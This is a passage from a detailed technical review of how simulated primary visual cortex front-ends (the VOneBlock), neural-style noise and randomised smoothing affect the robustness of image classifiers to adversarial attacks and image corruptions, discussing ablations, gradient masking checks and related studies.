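In another control, from an earlier V1 study, Federer and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers of similar statistics. Training still improved the network's accuracy and its resistance to wrong labels in the training set. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the instability of V1 responses, which change with the slightest shift of the image or of the animal's gaze. That explanation does not account for Safarani and colleagues' result, in which shuffling destroyed the gain. They had more neurons and more images, and their targets came from a predictor that removes variation between presentations.

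The predictor accounts for a good part of their effect. Recorded responses raised the robustness score by 9 points, and predicted ones raised it by 18. Safarani and colleagues suggest two reasons. The predictions are less noisy, and they cover all 100,000 pictures in the classifier's training set, whereas the recordings cover only 24,000 pictures, none of them in that set. Training with predicted responses to only the pictures that the monkeys saw would separate the two explanations. Jain and colleagues used only recorded responses and say that adding a predictor is the most likely way to improve their method. A predictor can supply responses to many more pictures, but it is reliable only for pictures like those shown during recording. For this reason, Shao and colleagues chose the 50 ImageNet categories closest to the photographs that their participant had seen.

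## The simulated primary visual cortex placed in front of a network

A network trained on brain recordings can meet its target in many ways, few of which need to resemble the brain's circuitry. Dapello and colleagues instead made the first stage of processing a fixed simulation of V1, which they built from published measurements. They call the simulation the VOneBlock, and its combination with an ordinary network a VOneNet. The idea came from their finding that networks that better predict the responses of monkey V1 neurons also tend to resist weak attacks better.

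### From pixels to simulated V1 responses

The VOneBlock takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and scans it with Gabor filters, each 25 pixels wide. A filter moves four pixels at a time, which gives a map of 56 by 56 outputs. Its weights follow the formula

$$G(u,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{u^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{v^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f u+\varphi)$$

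where $u$ and $v$ are positions across and along the filter's stripes. The cosine draws the stripes, with spatial frequency $f$ and phase $\varphi$, which sets where the light and dark stripes fall. The exponential fades them out towards the edges. The widths are $\sigma_x=n_x/f$ and $\sigma_y=n_y/f$, so $n_x$ and $n_y$ give the filter's size in cycles of its own stripes.

Physiologists measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, but a digital photograph has no size in degrees until someone chooses a viewing distance. Dapello and colleagues assumed each photograph covers 8 degrees, which gives 28 pixels per degree. The stripes of a filter tuned to 2 cycles per degree then repeat every 14 pixels, or 16 times across the photograph.

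Each filter's angle and frequency were drawn at random from distributions that earlier studies had measured in monkeys. $n_x$ and $n_y$ were drawn from a measured joint distribution, and the phase from a uniform one. Frequencies are capped at 5.6 cycles per degree because the photographs cannot show much finer stripes. Each filter takes input from only one of the three colour channels. The filters vary far more in size and frequency than those an ordinary network learns in its first layer.

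The block has 512 channels, half of them simple cells and half complex cells. If $g_\varphi$ is the output of a filter with phase $\varphi$, the two kinds of cell respond with

$$S=\max(0,\,g_\varphi),\qquad C=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{g_\varphi^2+g_{\varphi+90^\circ}^2}$$

Suppose the two filters of a complex cell give outputs of 3 and 4. The cell's response is $5/\sqrt2$, or about 3.5, and a simple cell that uses only the first filter responds with 3. If the pattern then shifts by a quarter of a cycle, the outputs may become −4 and 3. The complex cell's response is still about 3.5, but the simple cell's drops to 0.

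The next stage rescales the responses to match the average spike count of monkey V1 cells in 25 milliseconds, adds Gaussian noise whose variance equals each response, and undoes the rescaling. Dapello and colleagues chose Gaussian noise over true Poisson counts because whole-number counts have no usable gradient and would have caused gradient masking.

The block turns about 150,000 pixel values into 1.6 million responses, and a trainable layer then compresses them. This layer is a 1 by 1 convolution, which forms weighted sums at each of the 56 by 56 positions, using only the 512 responses at that position. In the version built on ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, 64 of these sums at each position replace the output of the original first stage, and the remaining layers are unchanged.

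Dapello and colleagues trained all the layers behind the block from scratch, so one cannot simply attach the block to a finished network. They used ordinary labelled photographs and no adversarial examples. The MIT News article *Neuroscientists find a way to make object-recognition models perform better* lists as an advantage that the model needs no additional training, which is true in the sense that it needs no training on adversarial examples.

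### How the attacks worked

Dapello and colleagues ran PGD for 64 steps on 5,000 ImageNet validation images and counted an attack as successful if it produced any wrong label. They set two perturbation budgets for each of three norms. The third norm, L1, is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

| Norm | Weaker budget | Stronger budget |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1/1020 | 1/255 |
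| L2 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| L1 | 40 | 160 |

The stronger budget in each norm is four times the weaker one. Even the stronger L2 and L1 budgets allow an average change of well under one grey level when spread evenly over the image. The white-box score is the average accuracy over all six settings.

Every operation in the VOneBlock has a gradient, so PGD could backpropagate the loss through the back-end, the noise and the filters to the pixels. Averaging 10 gradients per step lowered accuracy most under the stronger L-infinity attack, from 36.4% to 30.3%. It lowered the average over all six settings only from 52.8% to 51.1%.

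Several checks suggest that the attack was nearly as strong as it could be. Accuracy fell steadily to zero as the budget grew, and more steps always made the attack stronger. In a search over step sizes at 1/255, averaging as many as 128 gradients cut accuracy from about 29% to 26%, and extending the attack to 1,000 steps cut it by another half a percentage point. The ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.8% in the same test. Dapello and colleagues also switched the noise off and ran a different white-box attack, which searches along the decision boundary for the smallest successful perturbation. This attack gave almost the same scores as PGD. These checks address two of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list, but they don't include black-box attacks, which could have exposed a third.

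### The ImageNet results

Dapello and colleagues compared VOneResNet50 with an ordinary ResNet50 and two other networks. One was adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The other, then the leading network for robustness to common corruptions, was trained on noise patterns chosen to make it misclassify images and on photographs with altered textures.

| Network | Clean | White-box | Corruptions | Mean of attacks and corruptions | Mean of all three |
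|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% | 27.6% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% | 42.3% | 49.0% |
| Noise and texture training | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% | 34.9% | 48.0% |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 54.3% |

The front-end tripled white-box accuracy, even though the network was trained without adversarial examples. It lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points, whereas adversarial training lowered it by 13.2. The front-end also raised white-box accuracy when Dapello and colleagues put it in front of AlexNet and CORnet-S.

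The paper's main claim is that VOneNets beat ordinary networks by 18% and the best existing defences by 3% on a combined benchmark. Both figures are percentage-point differences in mean accuracy across attacks and corruptions. VOneResNet50 comes first in both averages but in none of the three separate tests. It leads the averages because each specialised defence does badly on the tests it wasn't designed for.

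Of VOneResNet50's 18-point lead over the ordinary network, 17.4 points come from the attacks and only 0.6 from corruptions. Its 3.3-point lead over adversarial training comes entirely from corruptions, since the adversarially trained network did slightly better under attack but much worse on corrupted images. VOneResNet50 would come first for any weight on the attacks between about 27% and 87%, so its ranking does not depend on the weighting being exactly equal.

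The size of the budgets matters more. An attack cannot raise a network's accuracy, so the adversarially trained network could score at most its clean accuracy of about 62.4% in any setting. VOneResNet50 scored 65.3% at the weaker L2 budget and 64.2% at the weaker L1 budget, so it would have scored higher in both comparisons even if the attacks had not lowered the other network's accuracy at all. VOneResNet50's higher clean accuracy, which matters most when the perturbations are tiny, therefore explains part of the near-tie in white-box accuracy.

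Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, retrained the two ResNet50 networks and got much the same result. Marques was also a lead author of the original study, so this replication comes from the same group. Their version of the block is built for a 7-degree field of view and includes finer filters. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

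| Attack | Ordinary ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% |
| L2, 0.15 | 37.2% | 66.2% |
| L2, 0.6 | 1.8% | 42.3% |
| L1, 40 | 33.6% | 64.5% |
| L1, 160 | 1.7% | 37.3% |

In all three norms, VOneResNet50 scores slightly higher at the stronger budget than the ordinary network does at the weaker one. This is what MIT News meant by calling the networks "about four times more resistant". However, the ordinary network's resistance is very low to begin with. When Piper and colleagues added budgets 4 and 16 times as large as the stronger ones, VOneResNet50 averaged 26.1% over all the settings, and an adversarially trained network averaged 31.3%.

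The average gain on common corruptions is small because large gains on some nearly cancel large losses on others. In the original study, accuracy rose from 47% to 63% on pixelated images and from 26% to 36% on images seen through simulated frosted glass, but fell from 44% to 30% in fog and from 39% to 29% at low contrast. The fog result matters more than the average when choosing a network for a car's camera.

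The gain on corruptions also depends on the network behind the block. On Tiny ImageNet, the block improved accuracy on corrupted images by 10.3% in relative terms with a ResNet18, but by only 2.8% with a VGG16 (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*). Dapello and colleagues called the block a generic front-end for resisting adversarial attacks. The 2024 study did not test attacks, so the evidence for that claim comes from the three networks Dapello and colleagues tested.

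Because the block changes the architecture, researchers can combine it with better training. In 2025, Piper and colleagues combined it with PRIME, which applies varied random transformations to the training images. PRIME alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images to 52.6%, and adding the VOneBlock raised it only to 53.4%. But the block doubled average accuracy over the wider range of attacks, from 14.3% to 28.7%, while lowering clean accuracy by 2 points.

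### What the filters and cell types contribute

Dapello and colleagues tested which parts of the block matter by changing one part at a time and training a new network for each change. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or took from the scores of the full VOneResNet50.

| Change to the block | Clean | White-box | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
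| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Simple cells in place of complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Complex cells in place of simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| Filter parameters drawn uniformly | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |

All these effects on white-box accuracy are small next to that of the noise, whose removal cost 30.6 points.

Filters for fine detail help against attacks but hurt on some corruptions. Removing them raised accuracy by about 7 points on noisy images and by 11.5 points on images seen through frosted glass, since both corruptions mostly destroy fine detail. It lowered accuracy by 9.5 points in fog, which mainly disturbs coarse detail. Removing them also lowered accuracy under attack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that relying on coarse detail makes a network robust, which seemed to explain much of the gain from mouse recordings. If that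 idea were right, a network with only coarse filters should have resisted attacks better. However, removing the fine filters also lowered accuracy on clean images, and at the weaker attack budgets the drop under attack was smaller than the drop on clean images. Fine filters may therefore help under attack mainly because they help the network recognise objects in general.

Replacing the complex cells with simple cells slightly improved clean accuracy but lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points at each of the stronger perturbation budgets. Complex cells' tolerance to small shifts could explain the drop, but so could their greater noise. Averaged over all positions of the stripes, a simple cell's response is $1/\pi$, or 0.32, times the strength of the pattern in its filter, and a complex cell's is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. The noise variance equals the response, so if both types of cell are rescaled by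 the same factor, complex cells have more than twice the noise variance. Part of the drop may therefore come from the reduction in noise when they are replaced.

The results on corruptions fit this explanation. Removing the complex cells changed accuracy in the same direction as removing the noise for all 15 types of corruption, usually by much less. Accuracy on foggy images, for example, improved by 4.3 points without complex cells and by 12.0 without noise. Many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, but agreement on all 15 is unlikely to be chance. Testing a variant without complex cells but with more noise to compensate would show whether the cells contribute anything of their own.

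Simple cells matter most on corrupted images, where removing them reduced accuracy for every type of corruption. They probably supply information that complex cells discard, such as which side of an edge is lighter.

Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, found the same division on Tiny ImageNet. They trained eight versions of the block, each with a ResNet18 behind it, but did not test adversarial attacks. The scores below are averages over the corruptions in each group.

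| Front-end | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 21.6% | 17.9% | 25.5% |
| Standard VOneBlock | 52.3% | 29.3% | 19.5% | 24.0% |
| Only low-frequency filters | 39.0% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 19.0% |
| Only high-frequency filters | 54.6% | 26.2% | 16.6% | 23.7% |
| Only simple cells | 52.8% | 32.0% | 21.6% | 25.3% |
| Only complex cells | 47.9% | 24.3% | 14.7% | 16.8% |

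Restricting the block to coarse filters nearly doubled accuracy on blurred images but lowered it by 20 points on clean ones. No single version clearly improved accuracy on every group of corruptions, but averaging the outputs of all eight networks did, although this requires running all eight on every image. The combined model's accuracy on corrupted images was 38% higher than the ordinary ResNet18's, and its clean accuracy was 59.3%. An average of eight standard VOneNets improved less, so the variety of front-ends helped as well as the number of networks.

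Dapello and colleagues varied the number of channels from 64 to 1,024. More channels improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images, but the versions with 64 and 128 channels were the most robust to attack, so they chose 512 as a compromise. VOneResNet50's robustness therefore does not come simply from having a wider first layer than the ordinary network.

### How much the biological detail matters

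In the last row of the ablation table, which bears most directly on the case for copying biology, Dapello and colleagues ignored the monkey measurements and drew each filter's parameters uniformly from the same ranges. White-box accuracy did not fall. At the stronger L-infinity budget it was 3 points higher, although scores varied by almost 2 points between training runs. They report no significant loss for this variant, although they also write that every change that made the block less like V1 reduced its overall robustness.

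The number of V1 cells that prefer each angle, size and frequency therefore makes no measurable difference to adversarial robustness. The filters themselves may still matter, because the uniform variant kept the striped filters, a wide range of sizes and frequencies taken from monkey data, both cell types and the noise. The experiment suggests that the detailed statistics that make the VOneBlock a model of the macaque do not help against attacks, though the general design of V1, which engineers have known and used for decades, may help.

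On corruptions, however, uniform sampling removed nearly all of the full block's benefit, losing 1.1 of the 1.2 points the block had gained over the ordinary network. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, found the same on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet18 and no noise. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy was 23.9% with biological sampling, 21.8% with uniform sampling and 22.1% with no front-end. Biological sampling did better than uniform sampling on every corruption. They did not run adversarial attacks.

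Their analysis suggests that this is because the two versions had different numbers of each kind of filter. Filters of the same kind responded similarly in both versions, and the next layer gave them similar weights. In monkeys, a cell's preferred frequency is related to the size of its receptive field, and some combinations hardly occur. Uniform sampling readily produces these rare combinations, including very small filters tuned to very high frequencies. These filters respond strongly and so dominate the input to later layers.

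At the extreme of the permitted range, such a filter has a standard deviation of about 0.3 pixels, so it covers little more than a single pixel and cannot average out noise. An engineer could exclude such filters without consulting any recordings. Barbulescu and colleagues conclude that a front-end must match V1 precisely to improve robustness, but they compared the monkey distribution with only one, poor alternative. A set of filters chosen for good engineering reasons would be a fairer comparison.

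The match to V1 is also less exact than it sounds, because it depends on the assumed field of view. Studies on Tiny ImageNet assume each picture covers 2 degrees instead of 8, so a filter tuned to 2 cycles per degree has 4 cycles across the picture, compared with 16 in the original ImageNet version. The monkey data set the filters' frequencies in cycles per degree, but the field of view the researchers choose determines which details of an object the filters pick up.

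A V1-like first stage also does not make the later layers behave more like the brain. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examines a property that researchers associate with biological vision, in which the responses to a video follow a straighter path than the raw images do. In a VOneNet with a CORnet back-end, the path straightens through the filters and cells, bends sharply at the noise stage, and does not recover its straightness in later layers.

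Other front-ends can also do much of what the VOneBlock does. The 2025 network of Piper and colleagues puts a simulation of the retina and the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to V1, in front of the VOneBlock. Removing the VOneBlock from that network lowered white-box accuracy on the original six settings only from 53.8% to 51.8%, and raised clean accuracy by about a point. Su and Kempe replaced the block with a standard mathematical transform and plain Gaussian noise rather than a model of biology, and this withstood stronger attacks better.

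## What the simulated neural noise contributes

Removing the VOneBlock's noise lowered VOneResNet50's accuracy under white-box attack by 30.6 points, far more than any change to the filters or cell types, and left the network only slightly ahead of an ordinary ResNet50. Most of the network's resistance to attack therefore depends on noise, which engineers can add to almost any network. But noise can also make an attacker's gradients unreliable without making a network more robust, so the drop does not by itself show that the noise improves robustness.

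### How large the noise is

Once the block has rescaled its responses to monkey V1 data, the average response to an image is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, and a unit that the image does not drive keeps a spontaneous rate of 0.073 spikes. If $R$ is the rescaled response, the unit's output is

$$R+\sqrt{R}\,z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

with a new random $z$ for every unit each time the network processes an image. For an average unit, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57, which is larger than the response itself.

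Suppose an attack raises this unit's mean response from 0.324 to 0.374. The shift of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 0.57, so a later layer that read only this unit could hardly detect it. But later layers read many units, and the noise in each is independent. If a layer adds up $n$ units that the attack has shifted by 0.05 each, the total shift is $0.05n$, while the standard deviation of the total noise is only $0.57\sqrt{n}$. The two are equal at about 130 units, and the block has 1.6 million. An attack that shifts many units together can therefore stand out from the noise even if each shift is tiny.

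The spontaneous rate may explain some of the losses on corrupted images. It gives even a unit that does not respond to the image noise with a standard deviation of 0.27. Fog and low contrast weaken the responses to the image but do not reduce this minimum noise. Removing the noise raised accuracy by 10 points at low contrast and by slightly more in fog.

The amount of noise does not need to match the biology closely. Over 200 milliseconds, a V1 cell fires 1.38 spikes on average, so the standard deviation falls from 176% of the mean response to 85%. Dapello and colleagues tried windows from 25 to 200 milliseconds and found only small differences in robustness, though shorter windows tended to give slightly more.

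### Accuracy without the noise

The table compares the full network with the version that never had noise. The middle column is the full network's scores minus the drops that Dapello and colleagues published. The ordinary network's scores come from the replication by Piper and colleagues.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 without noise | VOneResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 1/1020 | 23.4% | 29.7% | 61.9% |
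| L-infinity, 1/255 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 30.3% |
| L2, 0.15 | 37.2% | 43.7% | 65.3% |
| L2, 0.6 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 44.3% |
| L1, 40 | 33.6% | 40.5% | 64.2% |
| L1, 160 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 40.4% |
| Average | 16.4% | 20.5% | 51.1% |

Without noise, the simulated V1 improves accuracy under attack by about 4 points on average and by almost nothing at the larger perturbation budgets. Removing the noise also raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, to 74.3%, so the noise accounts for two thirds of the clean accuracy lost when the simulated V1 is added.

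Dapello and colleagues point out that the versions with and without noise predict the responses of real V1 neurons about equally well. This standard measure of similarity to V1 therefore cannot explain why one version is much more robust than the other.

The noise alone accounts for only part of the VOneBlock's benefit. Dapello and colleagues added the same noise, rescaled in the same way, after the first stage of an ordinary ResNet50. The full VOneBlock raises mean accuracy across attacks and corruptions by 18 points, while the noise alone raises it by less than 9 and the block without noise by 3.4. At least 5 or 6 points of the gain therefore appear only when the network has both the block and the noise.

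This interaction is the best evidence that V1-like filters matter for adversarial robustness, but the comparison changes more than the shape of the filters. The VOneBlock's filters are fixed, while the ordinary network's first stage can adapt to the noise during training. It might, for example, learn stronger responses, which are less noisy relative to their size because doubling a response raises the noise by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$. Freezing the first stage of a trained ResNet50 before adding noise would show whether the benefit comes from V1-like filters or from fixed ones.

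*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) also reports that noise helps only in combination with a biological model. Randomness made its simulated retinas more robust, but not two image-processing defences, JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of grey levels. However, two of its three noisy models were more accurate under the multi-step attack PGD (83% and 85%) than under the single-step attack (76% and 79%). This is a warning sign of gradient masking, unless the single-step attack was allowed larger changes to the image.

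### Noise during training and noise during the attack

Noise could protect a network in two ways. While the network is in use, noise could make it harder to attack, because the gradient changes on every pass and a small shift in the responses may be lost among random ones. During training, noise could make the later layers learn features that tolerate such shifts.

Dapello and colleagues trained VOneResNet50 with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the classification. More than half of the robustness gain remained, which implies a white-box accuracy of at least 34%. Without noise, the attacker has exact gradients, so random gradients cannot explain this part of the gain.

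A simple model shows how training could have this effect. Suppose a classifier draws a flat boundary through the space of V1 responses, and let $d$ be the distance from an image's response to that boundary. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, it pushes the response onto the wrong side with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The classifier is wrong 16% of the time at $d=\sigma$ and 2.3% of the time at $d=2\sigma$. Training can reduce these errors only by moving the boundary away from the images' responses. The boundary stays there when the noise is removed, so an attacker has to move a response farther to change its classification.

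Deep networks do not have flat decision boundaries, however, and random noise almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose. The comparison network trained on noisy and retextured photographs was hardly more robust to white-box attack than the ordinary ResNet50. Training with noise is therefore not enough by itself, and where the noise acts in the network evidently matters.

### Randomised smoothing

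One method turns noise into a provable defence without any biology. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to the pixels, classify many noisy copies of the image and return the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

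$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. If $\sigma=0.5$ and the network gives one class to 90% of the copies and another to 10%, the radius is $0.5\times1.28$, or 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst network that could have produced those votes. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. Among all networks that label 90% of the original cloud correctly, the shift does the most harm to the one with a flat boundary at right angles to it. That boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre to keep 90% of the cloud on the correct side. The majority therefore changes only when the cloud has moved that far, and every other such network withstands at least as large a shift.

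Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as drowning out the perturbation. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a total length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius in the example. But the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and its standard deviation along the direction the attacker chose is only 0.5. The guarantee depends on this standard deviation. Similarly, in the V1 example, a coordinated shift of 130 units could match the noise.

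On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed 49% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. With more noise, they guaranteed 37% at a radius of 1 and 19% at a radius of 2, with 57% clean accuracy. These results also imply L-infinity guarantees, because changing all 150,528 values by $\epsilon$ gives an L2 length of $388\epsilon$. An L-infinity budget of 1/1020 gives a length of 0.38, so smoothing guarantees at least 49% accuracy there. A budget of 1/255 gives 1.52, where smoothing guarantees at least 19%. VOneResNet50 had 61.9% and 30.3% accuracy under PGD at these two budgets, but a better attack could lower those scores.

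VOneResNet50 has no such guarantee. It classifies each image in a single pass without a vote, and the theorem requires noise of constant strength, whereas the model's noise depends on the image, so a perturbation changes the spread of the responses as well as their mean. The theorem would apply to the V1 responses, instead of the pixels, if the block added constant Gaussian noise and the network voted over many passes. If the fixed filters can enlarge a perturbation by at most a factor $K$, a radius $r$ in the space of responses guarantees a radius of at least $r/K$ in pixels. Fixing the filters helps because training then cannot increase $K$.

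*LipNeXt* (2026) reports that the votes take thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, and that each certificate is only statistical, with false certificates usually kept below 0.1%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, which makes the method almost ten times faster.

### Overlapping clouds of responses

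A noisy network responds differently each time it is shown the same image, and these responses form a cloud. The responses to all permitted perturbations of that image form a second cloud. If the two clouds overlap, later layers cannot reliably distinguish an attacked image from a clean one, and the attack should have little effect.

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) compared these clouds in an ordinary ResNet50, an adversarially trained one and two versions of VOneResNet50. They perturbed 100 ImageNet photographs 50 times each and measured the width of the resulting clouds at successive layers. They also measured capacity, the number of clouds per dimension that flat boundaries can separate.

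The adversarially trained network kept the cloud of responses to perturbed versions of an image narrow from layer to layer, so small changes to the image remained small. In the VOneNets the cloud widened, as it did in the ordinary network. The VOneNets differed from the ordinary network in that small perturbations hardly reduced capacity compared with clean images, whose responses the noise had already spread out. An ordinary ResNet50 with added noise showed the same pattern, while a VOneResNet50 without noise resembled the ordinary network, so the pattern comes from the noise and not from the V1 filters.

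The later layers also removed part of the noise. Capacity for clean images rose from 0.13 at the output of the VOneBlock to 0.91 at the last layer before classification. A network without noise would have the maximum of 2 at that layer. This fits the idea that training with noise makes later layers bring scattered responses closer together.

The 2021 study tested for overlap directly by training a linear classifier to separate responses to a clean image from responses to attacked versions of it. An overlap score of 1 means the classifier did no better than guessing, and 0 means it separated them perfectly. Overlap was high for weak attacks and fell as the attacks grew stronger. It also increased with the amount of noise.

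These scores probably overstate how well the noise hides an attack. For the ImageNet network, the classifier received only 5,000 random combinations of the block's 1.6 million responses. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, this reduction shrinks the shift caused by an attack by a factor of about 18 but leaves the noise along each direction unchanged. A layer with access to all the responses could detect a shift 18 times the noise almost perfectly, but after the reduction that shift would only equal the noise. Even an ideal classifier would then be wrong 31% of the time, which corresponds to an overlap score of 0.62. The test shows that overlap grows as perturbations shrink, but not that an attack at 1/255 is hidden from the rest of the network.

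### Noise in hearing, and how much to add

The same study tested whether noise also protects networks that process sound. The networks had to recognise which of 793 words was spoken in the middle of a two-second clip. A fixed simulation of the ear split the sound into 211 frequency bands, and a ResNet50 classified the result. The noisy version added plain Gaussian noise to the simulated ear's output. An attacker could change each point of the sound wave by up to 0.001, or 1% of the clip's typical amplitude.

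Noise made the network almost as robust to this attack as adversarial training did, and training took about 18 hours instead of 114. As in vision, part of the benefit remained when Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off after training. The attacks used 32 steps of PGD and averaged eight gradients per step, and averaging more gradients did not make them stronger. The adversarially trained network was still clearly more robust to L2 attacks, which it had not been trained on. The accuracy figures come from only 100 audio clips, and people can often hear perturbations that fool such networks.

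Robustness in the hearing network peaked when the standard deviation of the noise was about nine tenths of the average response. In a small VOneNet trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack also rose and then fell as the noise grew, while clean accuracy fell steadily. More noise made the responses to clean and attacked images overlap more, but it also made the responses to different classes overlap, so the network lost information about what the image showed.

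The best noise level depends on the type of noise. When the variance followed each unit's response, as in V1, robustness rose with the noise level and then roughly levelled off instead of falling, probably because such noise spares weakly responding units, whereas noise of constant variance can swamp them. The V1-like noise is therefore easier to tune on CIFAR-10, but it adds little robustness when the noise level is well chosen. On ImageNet, a VOneResNet50 with constant-variance noise was only marginally less robust than the original. Su and Kempe later also used plain Gaussian noise, applied after a wavelet transform.

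### Noise with a structure

The VOneBlock's noise is independent from unit to unit, whereas variability in cortex is structured. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Neuronal Noise in Cortex Help Generalization?*, found that cortical noise aligned better with the changes within a movie clip than with the differences between clips. Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Cortical Varibility in Supporting Few-shot Generalization*, used a simplified model to derive that useful variability should be large in the directions in which members of one class differ and small in the direction perpendicular to the boundary between two classes.

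In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested structured noise in a small convolutional network that classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. They compared the trained network's activations at one layer for clean and attacked versions of the training images, and calculated the covariance of the differences. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers on clean images.

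The comparison covered three kinds of noise with the same total variance. Plain noise had equal strength in every unit, unit-specific noise varied in strength between units, and correlated noise used the full covariance. The table gives accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.16, or about 41/255. AutoPGD is the version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

| Attack | No noise | Plain | Unit-specific | Correlated |
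|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| Single gradient step | 16% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| Square Attack | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

Correlated noise defended best against all four attacks, by a wide margin against the two iterative white-box attacks. It showed a similar advantage in a vision transformer, a different type of network, on CIFAR-10 when Preble and colleagues chose the best noise level.

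The likely reason is that attacks shift the responses of many units together. Take 100 units with a total noise variance of 200. If the noise is spread evenly across all directions, its standard deviation along any one of them is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. If half the variance lies along the direction in which attacks push the responses, the standard deviation there is about 10. The later layers then have to tolerate much larger shifts in that direction, and they cannot average this noise away by pooling units.

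The noise covariance came from the network's own reactions to attacks, not from recorded neurons, so this result does not show that biologically shaped noise works better than plain noise. The result also partly contradicts the theory behind it, because attacks push responses towards the decision boundary, and noise fitted to those responses should therefore be strong where Venkatesh and colleagues say it should be weak. Preble and colleagues see the loss of clean accuracy as a sign that they have not found the ideal noise shape.

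Preble and colleagues also calculated the covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise instead of attacks. Against AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04, this gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for the covariance fitted to AutoPGD. At 0.18, it gave 33%, compared with 25%. The useful structure may therefore simply be the directions in which the early layers amplify small changes to the pixels. By contrast, noise fitted to rotation or motion blur helped mainly against the change it was fitted to.

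The advantage of correlated noise also depends on the layer. With noise in the second layer and a perturbation budget of 0.10, accuracy under AutoPGD was 54% with correlated noise and 26% with plain noise. With noise in the first layer, accuracy was 49% with correlated noise and 50% with plain noise, and unit-specific noise did best with 56%. The VOneBlock also adds its noise at the first stage, so correlating that noise might not help.

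Preble and colleagues do not report averaging gradients over the noise, so stronger attacks might lower all these scores. Adversarial training protected the network better than correlated noise did, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57%. At low and moderate budgets, even plain noise on the pixels generally gave better protection than correlated noise inside the network.

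## Results under stronger attacks and against non-biological substitutes

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) described a defence that seemed to make small networks almost immune to attack. Within two weeks, two other researchers reduced the accuracy of similar networks to nearly zero. This episode is useful for judging later brain-inspired defences, including the simulated V1.

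### The saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli took their idea from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Only around 10 to 100 inputs can simply add together, because active channels in the membrane keep the dendrite from behaving like a passive cable, which would sum them all. Many parts of a dendrite act more like switches that are well below or well above their threshold, so a small disturbance has little effect. Units in an artificial network often add up far more inputs, which lets an attacker combine many tiny changes into a large one.

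They did not simulate dendrites. Instead, they trained ordinary units to operate in saturation, the flat part of the activation function, where a change in the input hardly changes the output. They did this by adding a penalty to the classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_i \phi_c(h_i^{l})$$

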